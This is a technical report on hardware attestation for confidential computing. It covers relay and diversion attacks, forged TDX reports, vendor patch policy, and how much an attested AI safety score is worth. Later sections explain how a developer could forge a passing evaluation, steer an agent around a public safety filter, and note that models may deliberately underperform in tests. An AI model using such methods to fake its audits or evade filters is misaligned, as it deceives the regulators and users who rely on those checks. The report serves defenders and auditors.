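A genuine, recent and correctly signed attestation report can still mislead the verifier, because the machine that signed it may not be the one running the workload. The TEE.fail researchers used this to present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. In 2026 a separate group analysed seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection and found that none prevented relay attacks. Chip makers and researchers now propose adding evidence of where a processor is, but the verifier must then trust whoever vouches for the location.

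### Borrowing another computer's GPU report

NVIDIA's attestation report identifies a GPU and its firmware but not the virtual machine using it, so software has to link the two. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes how an AI service for private messages does this. When the confidential virtual machine starts, it requests the GPU's report, compares it with the expected values and shuts down if the check fails. It then sends data to the GPU over an encrypted connection. Anyone who verifies the virtual machine's measurement knows that its code makes this check.

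The link breaks if an attacker can forge the CPU's report. Chuang and colleagues, who had already read a PCK from the memory bus, demonstrated this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running ordinary software containers in TDX. Their forged TDX reports described a virtual machine that did not exist, so no trustworthy code had checked the GPU. They then supplied a GPU report from a different computer. Two dstack applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for language models, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

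A fresh random challenge does not prevent this. In the safety test, a dishonest developer could respond as follows:

1. The verifier sends a random number.
2. The developer forwards the number to a genuine GPU that it rents from a cloud provider.
3. The GPU signs a report that includes the number.
4. The developer returns this report along with a forged TDX report that includes the same number.

The number proves that a real GPU signed the report after the verifier asked for it, but it does not show which computer the GPU is in, because anyone who receives the number can pass it on.

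Chuang and colleagues had to break only Intel's hardware to pass a check that requires signatures from two vendors.

### Diversion: the right program on the wrong server

Attackers can also misuse genuine CPU reports. This matters less for a published safety score, because the report contains a hash of the result, and anyone can check the result against it without connecting to the machine. The danger is greater before that, when the auditor uploads its secret questions and the developer uploads its weights. Each needs to know that its connection leads to the TEE that signed the report.

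These connections normally use TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. The client and server begin with a handshake, in which they agree on a shared secret by the Diffie–Hellman method, which Secret Network's enclaves also use. The client sends *g*ˣ and the server sends *g*ʸ, but they keep *x* and *y* private. Both then derive their encryption keys from the shared secret *g*ˣʸ. The server also presents a certificate to prove its identity.

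Attested TLS adds an attestation report to ordinary TLS. In two versions, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard, the server sends the report in place of its usual certificate. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura showed in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026) that this permits a diversion attack. The client learns which software the server runs but not whose server it is, so an attacker can redirect the connection to a different machine running the same software. The report is genuine and the measurement is correct, but the attacker may have attached an interposer to that machine.

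### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

In a relay attack on attested TLS, the client's connection ends at the attacker's computer, which needs no TEE, while the report comes from a genuine TEE elsewhere.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test whether TLS designs prevent this. They required the following:

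If a client accepts report *R* on a connection with key *k*₁, and a server issued *R* on a connection with key *k*₂, then *k*₁ = *k*₂.

The researchers applied this test to three keys: the shared secret *g*ˣʸ, the key that protects the rest of the handshake, and the key that protects the data sent afterwards. Only the result for the third key shows whether an auditor's questions are safe.

A TEE can tie its report to a connection by placing a value from the handshake in the report's 64-byte data field. The researchers considered four values:

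- the random number that every TLS client sends
- a separate random number for attestation
- a value that both sides calculate from the client's first message
- the public half of a key pair that the server uses to sign the handshake

They tested each value alone and three combinations, and all seven designs allowed relay attacks.

A random number fails here, as in the GPU example, because the attacker can forward it. The server's public key offers better protection, because an attacker needs the matching private key to sign the handshake. But an attacker who has stolen that private key, as the TEE.fail researchers stole a private key used by OpenSSL, can impersonate the TEE while presenting its genuine report. Combining the public key with a random number does not stop this attacker, who can still forward the number.

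None of the four values depends on *g*ˣʸ, the secret that only the two ends of a connection share, so the report contains nothing unique to the client's own connection.

### Affected products and the vendors' replies

The researchers first told a vendor in October 2025. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list the products they found vulnerable and what happened next:

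| Product | Value in the report | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Random number and public key | Published a security advisory in March 2026 |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Random number and public key | Published an advisory in July; still vulnerable in September, according to the researchers |
| Demonstration code from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Random number and public key | Archived the code in July |
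| Privasys | Not listed | Published advisories in September and moved attestation to after the handshake |
| Meta's Private Processing | TLS random number; later, a random number and public key | Updated its design; still vulnerable in September, according to the researchers |

Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges the limitations and sets out a plan to fix them. Meta's white paper, updated in October, still describes RA-TLS connections. It also describes a defence against targeting, in which the system chooses a TEE for each user without knowing who the user is. That makes it harder to single out one person, but an attacker could still intercept whoever happened to connect.

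The flaw in Cocos AI has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked and 5.3 for BadRAM. These scores are a poor guide to relative danger, though, since TEE.fail has no score. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing.

The flaw's severity depends largely on how easily an attacker can steal the TLS key. OffSeq's vulnerability summary, *CVE-2026-33697*, says stealing it requires physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. A server's owner could meet that condition with an interposer. Someone with that much access could probably steal an auditor's questions from the TEE directly, but a stolen TLS key also lets them collect data on another computer for as long as the TEE keeps using the key.

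Some mistakes removed even this obstacle. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed that its software could accept an AMD report with an empty data field, which means the report isn't tied to any connection. The flaw has a severity score of 9.1. Antipov (2026), in *Защищенные чаты WhatsApp и скрытая подмена серверов*, a Russian news report on the original research, mentions no attacks on real systems.

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the research discredits one way of tying reports to connections, not confidential computing as a whole. Anjuna sells a competing design, but its technical point is sound because there are better ways to tie them. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when both sides have their final keys, so that the TEE can include a value derived from those keys in its report. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client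 and the TEE, each with different keys, so the client would find a mismatch.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a method that works with existing server software. The report includes

*b* = Hash(server label, type of key exchange, *g*ʸ)

and the client calculates the same hash from the *g*ʸ it received. An attacker who wants to read the traffic must send a *g*ʸ of their own, which produces a different hash. The system must also refuse to attest values supplied by outsiders, so it accepts only a *g*ʸ that belongs to an active connection on its own machine.

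### BuilderNet and the forged cloud check

A secure connection to the right TEE does not help if the TEE's owner has tampered with the server. Some services therefore try to confirm that the server is in a data centre where the server's operator cannot open the case.

Allen and colleagues report that nearly half of the blocks on the Ethereum blockchain come from infrastructure that uses trusted computing. One such system, Flashbots' BuilderNet, assembles transactions into blocks and handles millions of dollars a month. It uses TDX to keep its server operators from seeing or exploiting users' pending transactions. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could use a forged TDX report to extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

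BuilderNet checked that a machine was in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but the check relied only on TDX. Someone who can forge any TDX report can also forge one that appears to come from Azure.

Flashbots replied that the researchers had attacked a non-production copy in a lab, and that the attack did not apply to the real system. It said it already restricts its operators to avoid physical attacks. This is a reasonable defence of the service, but it means users depend on Flashbots to choose operators and locations well, because the attestation report cannot establish who runs a machine or where it is.

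The WireTap researchers had already recommended "not allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes", according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

### Lists of approved processors

A more direct solution is to accept reports only from particular processors. Each Intel PCK certificate contains a permanent or resettable identifier for the machine, and each AMD attestation report contains a chip identifier. The verifier compares this identifier with a list of processors known to be in secure places.

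A list of accepted machines can stop a forger who has a stolen Intel key. The forger can write any report, but Intel's certificate for the key contains the identifier of the machine the key came from, and changing the certificate would invalidate Intel's signature. The forger would need a key from a machine on the list, so owning some other TDX server would no longer be enough.

*TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation running a server sign a certificate for its processor's identifier. The verifier checks this certificate alongside the usual attestation. The extra check added about 5 milliseconds in tests on TDX and SGX. If the organisation sells a server or discovers a break-in, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work in much the same way, but only for Intel processors. On AMD chips, cloud providers can load a signing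 key that replaces the chip's own and also ties a report to the provider, though AMD's documentation does not make clear whether other organisations can use one.

In the Proof of Cloud Alliance, several organisations keep a shared registry of processors and their locations, and a majority must approve each addition. The alliance's verification methods include sending members to inspect a machine and attaching tamper-evident radio tags.

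A list of approved machines does not protect against keys stolen from a machine before it was added. An attacker could extract a server's PCK at home and then place the server in an approved data centre, where the stolen key would carry an approved identifier. *TEE Anchor* suggests resetting the platform's keys when an organisation installs a machine.

Verifiers also need a reliable source for the identifiers. Sardar and colleagues list this among the main questions raised in discussions of internet standards. Cloud providers could publish lists of their processors, but they may be reluctant to.

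### Combining the report with a data centre's own evidence

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), written by a team mostly from Flashbots, proposes a system called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). DCEA uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records hashes of the software a server starts and signs them with its own key. The cloud provider certifies that the TPM belongs to a server in its data centre.

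Requesting TDX and TPM reports separately would repeat the GPU problem. An attacker could run the confidential virtual machine at home and forward the TPM request to a rented cloud server. Comparing the two sets of hashes would not expose this "mix-and-match" attack, because two machines running the same software produce the same hashes.

On a rented physical server, DCEA links the two reports in stages:

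1. The TPM records the host's software as it starts, including the hypervisor and a virtual TPM that serves the confidential virtual machine.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those records match the approved software.
3. The physical TPM signs the public half of this key.
4. The confidential virtual machine includes a hash of the public half in its TDX report.

If an attacker forwards a report from a different server's TPM, the key will not match the hash. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud and proved that the design detects relays by an attacker who controls all the host's software.

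Their proof assumes that the attacker cannot forge hardware signatures, but TEE.fail made this forgery possible. Someone with a stolen PCK could rent an approved server, obtain a genuine TPM report from it and write the hash of its key into a forged TDX report. This would repeat the weakness in BuilderNet's Azure check. To catch the forgery, the verifier would also have to compare the identifier in Intel's certificate with the cloud provider's list.

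A processor list shows who is responsible for a machine, but that organisation, or an employee, could still run a hostile hypervisor on it. On a rented physical server, DCEA lets the verifier check the hypervisor too. However, DCEA needs measurement registers that software can extend after launch. SEV-SNP lacks these, so DCEA does not cover the AMD servers on which most of the published hypervisor attacks work.

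### Who vouches for the location

All of these methods still require trust in the chip maker. They differ in whom else the verifier must trust:

| Evidence | Additional institution the verifier trusts |
|---|---|
| BuilderNet's restrictions on operators | Flashbots |
| AMD's key for cloud providers | The cloud provider |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The server's owner |
| *TEE Anchor* certificate | The organisation that signs it |
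| Proof of Cloud Alliance registry | A majority of the alliance's members |
| DCEA on an ordinary cloud virtual machine | The cloud provider, including the people who run its host software |
| DCEA on a rented physical server | The cloud provider, for physical security and TPM certificates |

For an attested safety test, the choice of who vouches for the machine matters more than the technology. If a developer tests its model on its own servers, an ownership certificate shows only that the developer vouches for itself. An auditor would need an outside organisation to confirm that the developer's staff cannot reach the machine.

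Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider is a suitable choice because it would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. That argument is weaker if the provider has a financial interest in the model passing the test.

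## What vendors patch, what they exclude and which defences remain

Intel and AMD do not promise that their TEEs can withstand a device on the memory bus, so cloud providers have to vouch for the physical security of their data centres. Both companies fix flaws that hostile software can exploit, usually with firmware updates that a verifier can require, but they have declined to fix WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. After Intel fixes a flaw, a verifier that keeps the default settings may still accept unpatched machines for another year.

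### Where the vendors draw the line

On the day TEE.fail became public, Intel announced that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" on such attacks, and mentioned WireTap and Battering RAM in the same notice. AMD said it would provide no mitigations for TEE.fail "since physical vector attacks are out of scope", the same reason it had given a month earlier for not fixing Battering RAM. DDRop also needs an interposer, so by the same reasoning it is out of scope.

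Vendors do patch some attacks by the host's software, though neither AMD nor Intel fixes all of them. AMD's notice on Fabricked, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, lists firmware fixes and the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. But when researchers showed that a hostile host could learn secrets from a TDX machine's pattern of memory accesses, Intel replied that programmers can prevent this inside the TEE by following the company's guidelines.

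AMD has sometimes fixed physical attacks anyway. For BadRAM, AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists new firmware and recommends good physical security and memory modules with locked settings. In December 2025 AMD fixed a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack as outside the threat model and the fix as "defense-in-depth". Firmware could fix both flaws, but it cannot replace the encryption engine that TEE.fail exploits. The official scope therefore seems to depend partly on what the companies can repair in chips they have already sold.

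The researchers object that customers buy TEEs so that they do not have to trust the operator. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it and the one that controls the data. De Meulemeester and colleagues argue in their work on DDRop that confidential computing should protect data even from the cloud provider, and that a single brief visit is enough to install their device. Some marketing encourages this expectation. NVIDIA tells developers that a TEE blocks access by "anyone with physical access to the servers", although its GPU confidential mode depends on Intel and AMD processors, whose makers do not promise this.

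The vendors' best argument is that data centres already have locks, guards and records of who enters. A bank that rents a confidential virtual machine may worry most about a hacker who takes over the hypervisor from another country and so cannot attach an interposer. For such a customer, building security provides much of the physical protection that the hardware lacks. However, as the security firm Hacken points out, relying on building security changes whom the customer must trust without removing the risk, because the provider's own staff can still reach the machine. It gives no protection if the operator is the adversary, as when a developer runs a safety test on its own servers.

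The choice of scope also affects how secure a vendor appears. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust*, a review of hardware flaws from 2023 to 2025, counts ten that outsiders found in AMD's newest platforms. It reports that outsiders broke no comparable guarantees on Intel's latest platforms. But the review excludes side channels as "frequently impractical in real world threat models", which leaves out TEE.fail, an attack that Intel lists as affecting its Xeon 6 chips.

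### How a fix reaches the verifier

When Intel accepts that a flaw is in scope, it starts a process called TCB recovery. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes the parts, which fit together as follows:

1. Intel announces the flaw and releases a fix, such as new microcode or a new TDX module.
2. Its certification service issues new PCK certificates and new reference data, which verifiers use to tell which versions are up to date.
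3. The server's operator installs the fix. Some hypervisors can replace the TDX module while the server is running. Other fixes need a new BIOS from the server's manufacturer and a full restart.
4. The verifier downloads the reference data and compares it with the versions in the machine's quote. If the machine is out of date, the verifier decides whether to accept it anyway.

Intel offers the reference data on two schedules. Verifiers that request "early" updates get the new requirements on the day Intel announces a flaw, while those that request "standard" updates, or make no choice, get them 12 months later.

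| TCB recovery | Early updates | Standard updates |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

Recovery 21 concerns flaws in the TDX module on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 servers. Intel (2026) rates them high severity in its advisory and warns that they may expose information or let an attacker gain privileges. In December 2026, ten months later, a verifier on the default schedule still does not require the fix.

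The delay gives operators time to update large numbers of servers without locking out their customers. An auditor who checks a few machines doesn't need that delay, and can request early updates and refuse any machine that lacks them.

The verifier's own software can also have flaws. Intel's verification library returns a verdict on each machine and a list of the known flaws that affect it. For a time the list could omit flaws in the TDX module, though the verdict was still correct. Intel released a fix in late 2025. Intel (2026) disclosed in August that the library could return too little detail for customers to check a platform's security. A verifier that accepted out-of-date machines unless they had particular flaws could have accepted a machine with one of those flaws.

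AMD's attestation reports include firmware versions and, for some fixes, a separate status bit. A fix may involve several parties. Google's researchers found that an attacker could load malicious microcode and defeat SEV's protections. The server maker MiTAC Computing says new microcode prevents this, but some machines also need new Secure Processor firmware to prove they have the fix. AMD's *IOMMU Write Buffer Vulnerability* describes another flaw that requires firmware and operating system updates, after which customers' virtual machines must shut down and start again.

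A fully patched machine may still be vulnerable to a close variant of an attack it was patched against. Mior worked despite AMD's fix for Fabricked, and *SKYFALL* exploited gaps in AMD's fixes for the Transient Scheduler Attacks.

### Eight weeks on Secret Network

*How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the website of the SGX.Fail study, reports how long computer manufacturers took to release BIOS updates after six well-known SGX flaws became public. The overall delay was almost two months, but some products had the fix before disclosure, others got it several months later, and some never got it.

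Services that rely on attestation must therefore either reject many of their users or accept machines with known flaws. PowerDVD, a program that used SGX to protect the decryption keys for Blu-ray films, accepted such machines. The researchers used Foreshadow, by then an old attack, to steal an attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor. They then ran PowerDVD's code outside SGX and signed their own attestation reports with the stolen key. PowerDVD's server accepted the reports as genuine and sent the researchers the film keys.

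Secret Network, the blockchain that TEE.fail later attacked, was exposed to ÆPIC Leak in 2022. Its master key could decrypt every private transaction since the current version of the chain began. The attack had two stages:

- **Join the network.** The researchers bought a PC with an affected processor and followed the public instructions for joining. The PC passed attestation and received an encrypted copy of the master key.
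- **Extract the key.** They used ÆPIC Leak to read the master key while the enclave was decrypting it. This took skill but no further contact with the network, so an attacker could do it months or years later.

Intel had known about ÆPIC Leak since December 2021, and the researchers who found it published it on 9 August 2022. Their attack code was public too. Intel's service kept accepting unpatched machines, and the company did not plan to complete its TCB recovery until March 2023. Secret Network stopped accepting new machines on 4 October, the day after it learned of the problem. Anyone who had joined with a vulnerable machine in the eight weeks since publication could keep the encrypted master key and extract it whenever they liked. Intel brought its recovery forward to 29 November, although popular servers and desktops would not get the update until January.

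Nobody can be sure whether anyone else stole the key. Secret Network (2022) reported that only about 20 machines of the affected type had joined since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own. It traced nearly all the rest to people it knew and said it was confident that no data had leaked. SGX.Fail argues that an attacker could have used an existing, unaffected machine to pass the key to a vulnerable one without leaving a record on the blockchain. Secret Network accepts that this was theoretically possible but considers it implausible. Its count is good evidence that nobody stole the key by openly joining with a vulnerable machine, but only weak evidence that nobody used the method SGX.Fail describes.

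The leak did not threaten users' money, because the blockchain had other means of checking that transactions were valid. Guy Zyskind, who ran the company behind the network, said the network "intentionally does not rely on SGX for correctness", according to The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022). The reader of an attested safety score relies on the TEE for the score's correctness and has no other way to check it.

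Secret Network was better prepared for WireTap in 2025. By the time the attack became public, the network had closed admission, limited participation to a list of trusted machines and replaced its master key. The new key protected only later data, so anyone who had already stolen the old one could still read earlier transactions. Hacken reports that Oasis already used short-lived transaction keys and could block individual processors. Phala announced that it would abandon SGX for TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing, but TEE.fail then forged TDX reports too and used them against Phala's toolkit.

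### Stolen keys and old reports

Intel and AMD can revoke a key only if they know it has been stolen, and researchers announce when they have extracted one. On 31 March 2026 a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies posted that he had extracted a key from a Gemini Lake computer, which uses one of Intel's low-cost Celeron or Pentium processors. The key decrypts the secret from which a chip of this type derives its SGX keys. Eight days later Intel (2026) replied that the work built on flaws dating back to 2017 and used a computer that lacked the latest fixes and the recommended factory settings. TDX was not affected, and Intel said it would update its attestation service for these chips.

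Reports signed with a stolen PCK look genuine. The vendor might learn of the theft if the forger signed something absurd or used one machine's identity in too many places, but a developer who forged a single plausible safety score would do neither.

Even a prompt revocation may come after people have relied on a report. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposed system for certifying private software, issues a certificate once and lets verifiers reuse it as long as they trust the hardware and firmware that produced it. If the vendor finds a flaw and revokes that version, the certificate fails verification, and the auditor must repeat the audit on an updated machine.

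This rule is right for a genuine result from a machine that later proves vulnerable. For a safety test, it means that someone must keep the exact weights and questions and pay to run the test again. Rerunning the test cannot undo a decision that a regulator or customer has already made. The rule also depends on the vendor revoking something. Intel and AMD treat interposer attacks as out of scope, so an attack of this kind does not by itself trigger a TCB recovery, and a certificate forged with a PCK that nobody has reported stolen would remain valid.

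Revoking a stolen key also invalidates every honest report that depends on it. The verifier cannot use the dates in the reports to tell honest ones from forged ones, since a forger can write any date. A public log of when each report first appeared would help, but only if someone could establish when the theft took place.

### Which defence stops which attack

**Hiding patterns in software.** Masking secrets with random numbers should defeat CipherLeaks, WireTap and TEE.fail, but only for the secrets that programmers mask. Masking can slow cryptographic code more than tenfold, which might be acceptable for Intel's two signing enclaves because they do little work. Secret Network said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to harden these enclaves itself, but called the task complex and high-risk. Masking does not stop DDRop, which works without recognising ciphertext.

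Server memory with authentication and freshness, using counters and an integrity tree like client SGX's, would stop the key theft in WireTap and TEE.fail and the replayed or dropped writes in BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop. No other single defence covers as many of the physical attacks. *Secure Scattered Memory* reports a slowdown of about 10% for its design, and a safety test that runs once could tolerate a much larger one.

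KU Leuven notes that the software fixes that followed BadRAM left the underlying hardware exposed. The missing protection has to be built into new chips, so customers cannot add it to servers they already own.

**Tamper detection.** Checking the memory at start-up stops BadRAM but not Battering RAM. Seals on the case could reveal that someone had opened it to install an interposer, if an independent person inspects them. But seals can't reveal tampering that happened before they were attached. The owner may already have extracted the PCK, so the inspector would have to seal the server first and then have it generate new keys.

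**Guarded premises.** Keeping the server out of the physical reach of its operator's adversaries prevents every attack that needs an interposer, and it requires no new chips. The verifier then needs evidence of where the machine is. Secret Network planned to admit machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud automatically, and said in 2025 that only Azure, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud offered suitable proof of location. Physical security does not stop a hacker who takes over the hypervisor, so the verifier must also require current firmware.

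| Defence | Attacks it stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring current firmware | Known software attacks, such as Fabricked and Mior; BadRAM | New software flaws; Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop; forged versions on AMD's Milan chips |
| Masking secrets in software | Key theft through repeated ciphertexts | Replayed or dropped writes; theft of unmasked secrets |
| Encryption with counters and a tree | Key theft through repeated ciphertexts; replayed or dropped writes | Watching addresses; leaks and faults inside the processor |
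| Seals, with new keys created afterwards | Undetected installation of an interposer | Tampering between inspections; software attacks |
| Guarded premises | Interposers installed by outsiders | Dishonest staff; software attacks; keys stolen before the server arrived |

An auditor can demand current firmware, fresh keys and a guarded building today. Only the chip makers can supply better memory encryption.

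### What replaces SGX

Intel announced in October 2026 that its forthcoming Diamond Rapids chips will be its last server processors to include SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The company will concentrate on TDX and support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. It had previously told customers it had no plans to drop SGX from its Xeon Scalable processors. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) describes the change as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for cloud providers by protecting whole virtual machines.

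The decision affects TDX because SGX enclaves hold the keys that sign its attestation quotes. Processors after Diamond Rapids will need to keep these keys elsewhere.

Removing SGX would end the risk that a flaw in an SGX enclave lets someone forge TDX reports. But if the replacement signing software still writes its secrets to main memory under deterministic encryption, an attacker with an interposer could recover them, as in TEE.fail. Intel could instead keep the keys inside the chip, as AMD does with its Secure Processor. TEE.fail does not report extracting AMD's VCEK, which suggests that this design is harder to attack from the memory bus. However, researchers have obtained signing keys from the Secure Processor by other means.

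Servers that sign TDX quotes with SGX will remain in use for years. An auditor who still accepts their reports would not benefit from a new design.

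## What an attested safety result is worth when the hardware can be broken

An attested safety score is strong evidence if nobody with a reason to cheat could reach the machine that signed it. If the developer owns the machine, the score is worth only somewhat more than the developer's word. Three published systems show how to tie a score or a safety check to a particular program and its inputs, and on current GPUs this adds little overhead to a test. All three rely on the hardware to keep its signing key secret and to report measurements accurately. Researchers have broken both assumptions on Intel and AMD servers.

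### From weights and questions to a signed score

The 2.4% toxicity score for Llama 3.1 came from a protocol called Attestable Audits. Schnabl and colleagues divide the protocol into three stages, the first of which is optional.

1. **Compress the model.** Some TEEs are too small for the full model. A TEE starts up, creates a new pair of encryption keys and attests to the public one. The developer checks the report, encrypts the weights with that key and uploads them. The program inside compresses the model, hashes both versions and publishes a report linking the two hashes.
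2. **Run the test.** Another TEE starts with new keys. After checking its report, the developer uploads the encrypted weights and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions. The test runs in a sandbox, so malicious code in the model or the test cannot interfere with the program that does the hashing. The TEE then signs a report that ties the overall score to the hashes of the weights, code and questions, and publishes it in a public log.
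3. **Serve the model.** The developer runs the public version of the model in a TEE too. This TEE fetches the published reports and stops if the hash of the weights does not match. With each answer, the user receives a report that links the model, its score, the prompt and the answer.

Without the last stage, a developer could test one model and deploy another. The stage also lets a user who receives a harmful answer show a regulator which audited model produced it.

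The developer cannot secretly repeat the test until it gets a lucky score, because the auditor must upload the questions again for each run. Each score still depends partly on chance. The same compressed model scored 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% on three set-ups, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to randomness in how the model chooses words. With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the signed figure is only a rough estimate of the model's true rate.

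The prototype used Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which had no access to a GPU. MMLU, in the last column, is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Toxic answers | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 2.4% | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 2.0% | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 1.7% | 48.6% |
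| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 2.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues say their prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure is for a CPU without an enclave. At their prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. It would need 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, enough for 500 answers of 200 tokens each, while the GPU would need eight minutes. The enclave would still cost less than $6. Speed is the bigger problem, because a much larger model would be too slow to test this way.

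### Attesting a GPU test or a chatbot's filter

PAL\*M removes most of this delay by using a TDX virtual machine with an H100 GPU. For a safety test, its report covers the type of operation, the verifier's random number, the GPU's own report, and hashes of the model, tokenizer, questions and score. Chantasantitam and colleagues ran MMLU on the uncompressed Llama 3.1 model in 7.7 minutes without these extra steps and 7.9 minutes with them. Most of the added time was spent on hashing. Both figures include any slowdown from TDX itself, which Allen and colleagues put at under 7% for a model of this size on a confidential H100.

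Some test sets are too large for protected memory and must stay on disk, where the host could change a question after the program has hashed the file. PAL\*M therefore hashes each question as the program reads it, and multiplies the results:

dataset hash = H(question 1 ‖ 1) × H(question 2 ‖ 2) × … mod *q*

where H is a hash function and *q* is a large prime number. The order of multiplication does not affect the product, so the program can read the questions in any order. The number attached to each question exposes a host that swaps two of them. With this method the same test took 8.8 minutes instead of 7.8.

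Proof-of-Guardrail certifies individual replies instead of a test score. Its attestation report shows that an AI agent's reply passed through a particular public safety filter. Jin and colleagues also used Nitro Enclaves, where generating and filtering replies took 25% to 38% longer. The agent needed a larger machine, which cost 18.5 times as much per hour, but still only $0.19.

They warn against presenting such a report as proof of safety, partly because the filter makes mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of the content it flagged was harmless. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can study it and design an agent that gets around it. The developer also loads the agent after the hardware has measured the program, so a bug in that program might let the agent bypass the filter. In the experiments, the filter model ran on an outside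 company's service. The report proved that the program called the service, but the verifier had to trust the company to run the right model.

An attested score likewise shows only that certain weights achieved a certain score on a certain test. The test may be poor, or the model may behave differently elsewhere. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. Such a model could be dangerous but look incapable. Allen and colleagues write that no generally effective method exists for finding a back door trained into a model, even with access to its weights.

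### Physical attackers in the papers and in the lab

Schnabl and colleagues say that their system must resist physical attackers, and that memory encryption keeps those attackers from the data. The second claim is wrong for TDX and SEV-SNP, which they suggest as alternatives to Nitro, because TEE.fail read secret keys from the encrypted memory traffic of both. Their prototype depends less on memory encryption, because a developer who rents a Nitro machine has no physical access to it. But Amazon runs the machine and signs the report, so readers have to trust Amazon, an assumption that Jin and colleagues state openly.

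PAL\*M excludes devices on the memory bus and swapped GPUs from its threat model. It uses Tamarin, an automated tool for checking security protocols, to verify that an attacker who controls the host cannot get a false result accepted. The proof assumes that Intel's attestation key never leaves the quoting enclave. An attacker with a stolen PCK does not need that key, because they can use the PCK to certify a new one.

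*πCreds* (2026) describes a system for issuing digital credentials from inside TEEs. It calls the theft of attestation keys through the memory bus practical and concludes that such theft "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". That is true for a verifier who accepts any genuine processor, but less so for one who accepts only listed processors in a guarded building. Allen and colleagues similarly conclude that, because TEEs are not designed to withstand physical attack, a verifier must judge the machine's surroundings separately from its report.

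### What a forger can invent

Suppose a developer's model has failed the test and the developer wants a report showing that it passed. The table compares what the developer could fake using a stolen PCK with what they could fake using a forged measurement on a real TEE server.

| Part of the report | With a stolen Intel PCK | With a forged measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the testing program | Invented | Replaced with the expected value |
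| Hashes of the weights, code and questions | Invented | Invented |
| Safety score | Invented | Invented |
| Verifier's random number | Copied from the request | Copied from the request |
| GPU report | Borrowed from another computer | Genuine or borrowed |
| Firmware versions | Can match an up-to-date machine | Genuine |
| Processor's identifier | Fixed by Intel's certificate | Genuine |

An attacker can make up everything that describes the test. The processor's identifier is the only detail that neither method can change, so a verifier should check it before relying on anything else.

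The developer can forge a report without knowing the auditor's questions, because their hash is public. However, the auditor could then say that it never took part in the test. A more careful forger would use a forged report at the start to get the questions from the auditor, then return a made-up score. The auditor would vouch for the result in good faith, and the developer would also have the questions.

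The hash can be the one for the weights of the model the developer plans to release. When users later connect to that model, a genuine TEE would confirm that the hash matches and attach the false score to every answer.

### Who keeps the machine

How easily someone could forge a score depends largely on whose building the server is in.

A developer that tests its model on its own servers has the physical access and software control that the attacks require, and it benefits from a good score. Attestation still makes cheating harder, because the developer needs specialist skills and some inexpensive equipment. The attacks could also expose the auditor's questions to the developer.

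In a commercial cloud, the developer cannot attach a device to the server. If it rents an ordinary virtual machine, it doesn't control the hypervisor either. The provider's staff could do both, which matters if the provider has invested in the developer or sells access to its models. The reader also needs evidence that the report came from the provider's data centre and not from the developer's own server.

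An independent evaluator, such as a government institute, could run the test on its own servers. The people with physical access would then have little reason to want a false pass, and anyone who trusts the evaluator could believe the score without attestation. The TEE would mainly protect the developer's weights from the evaluator, who could defeat that protection with an interposer. A developer with valuable weights may therefore refuse this arrangement.

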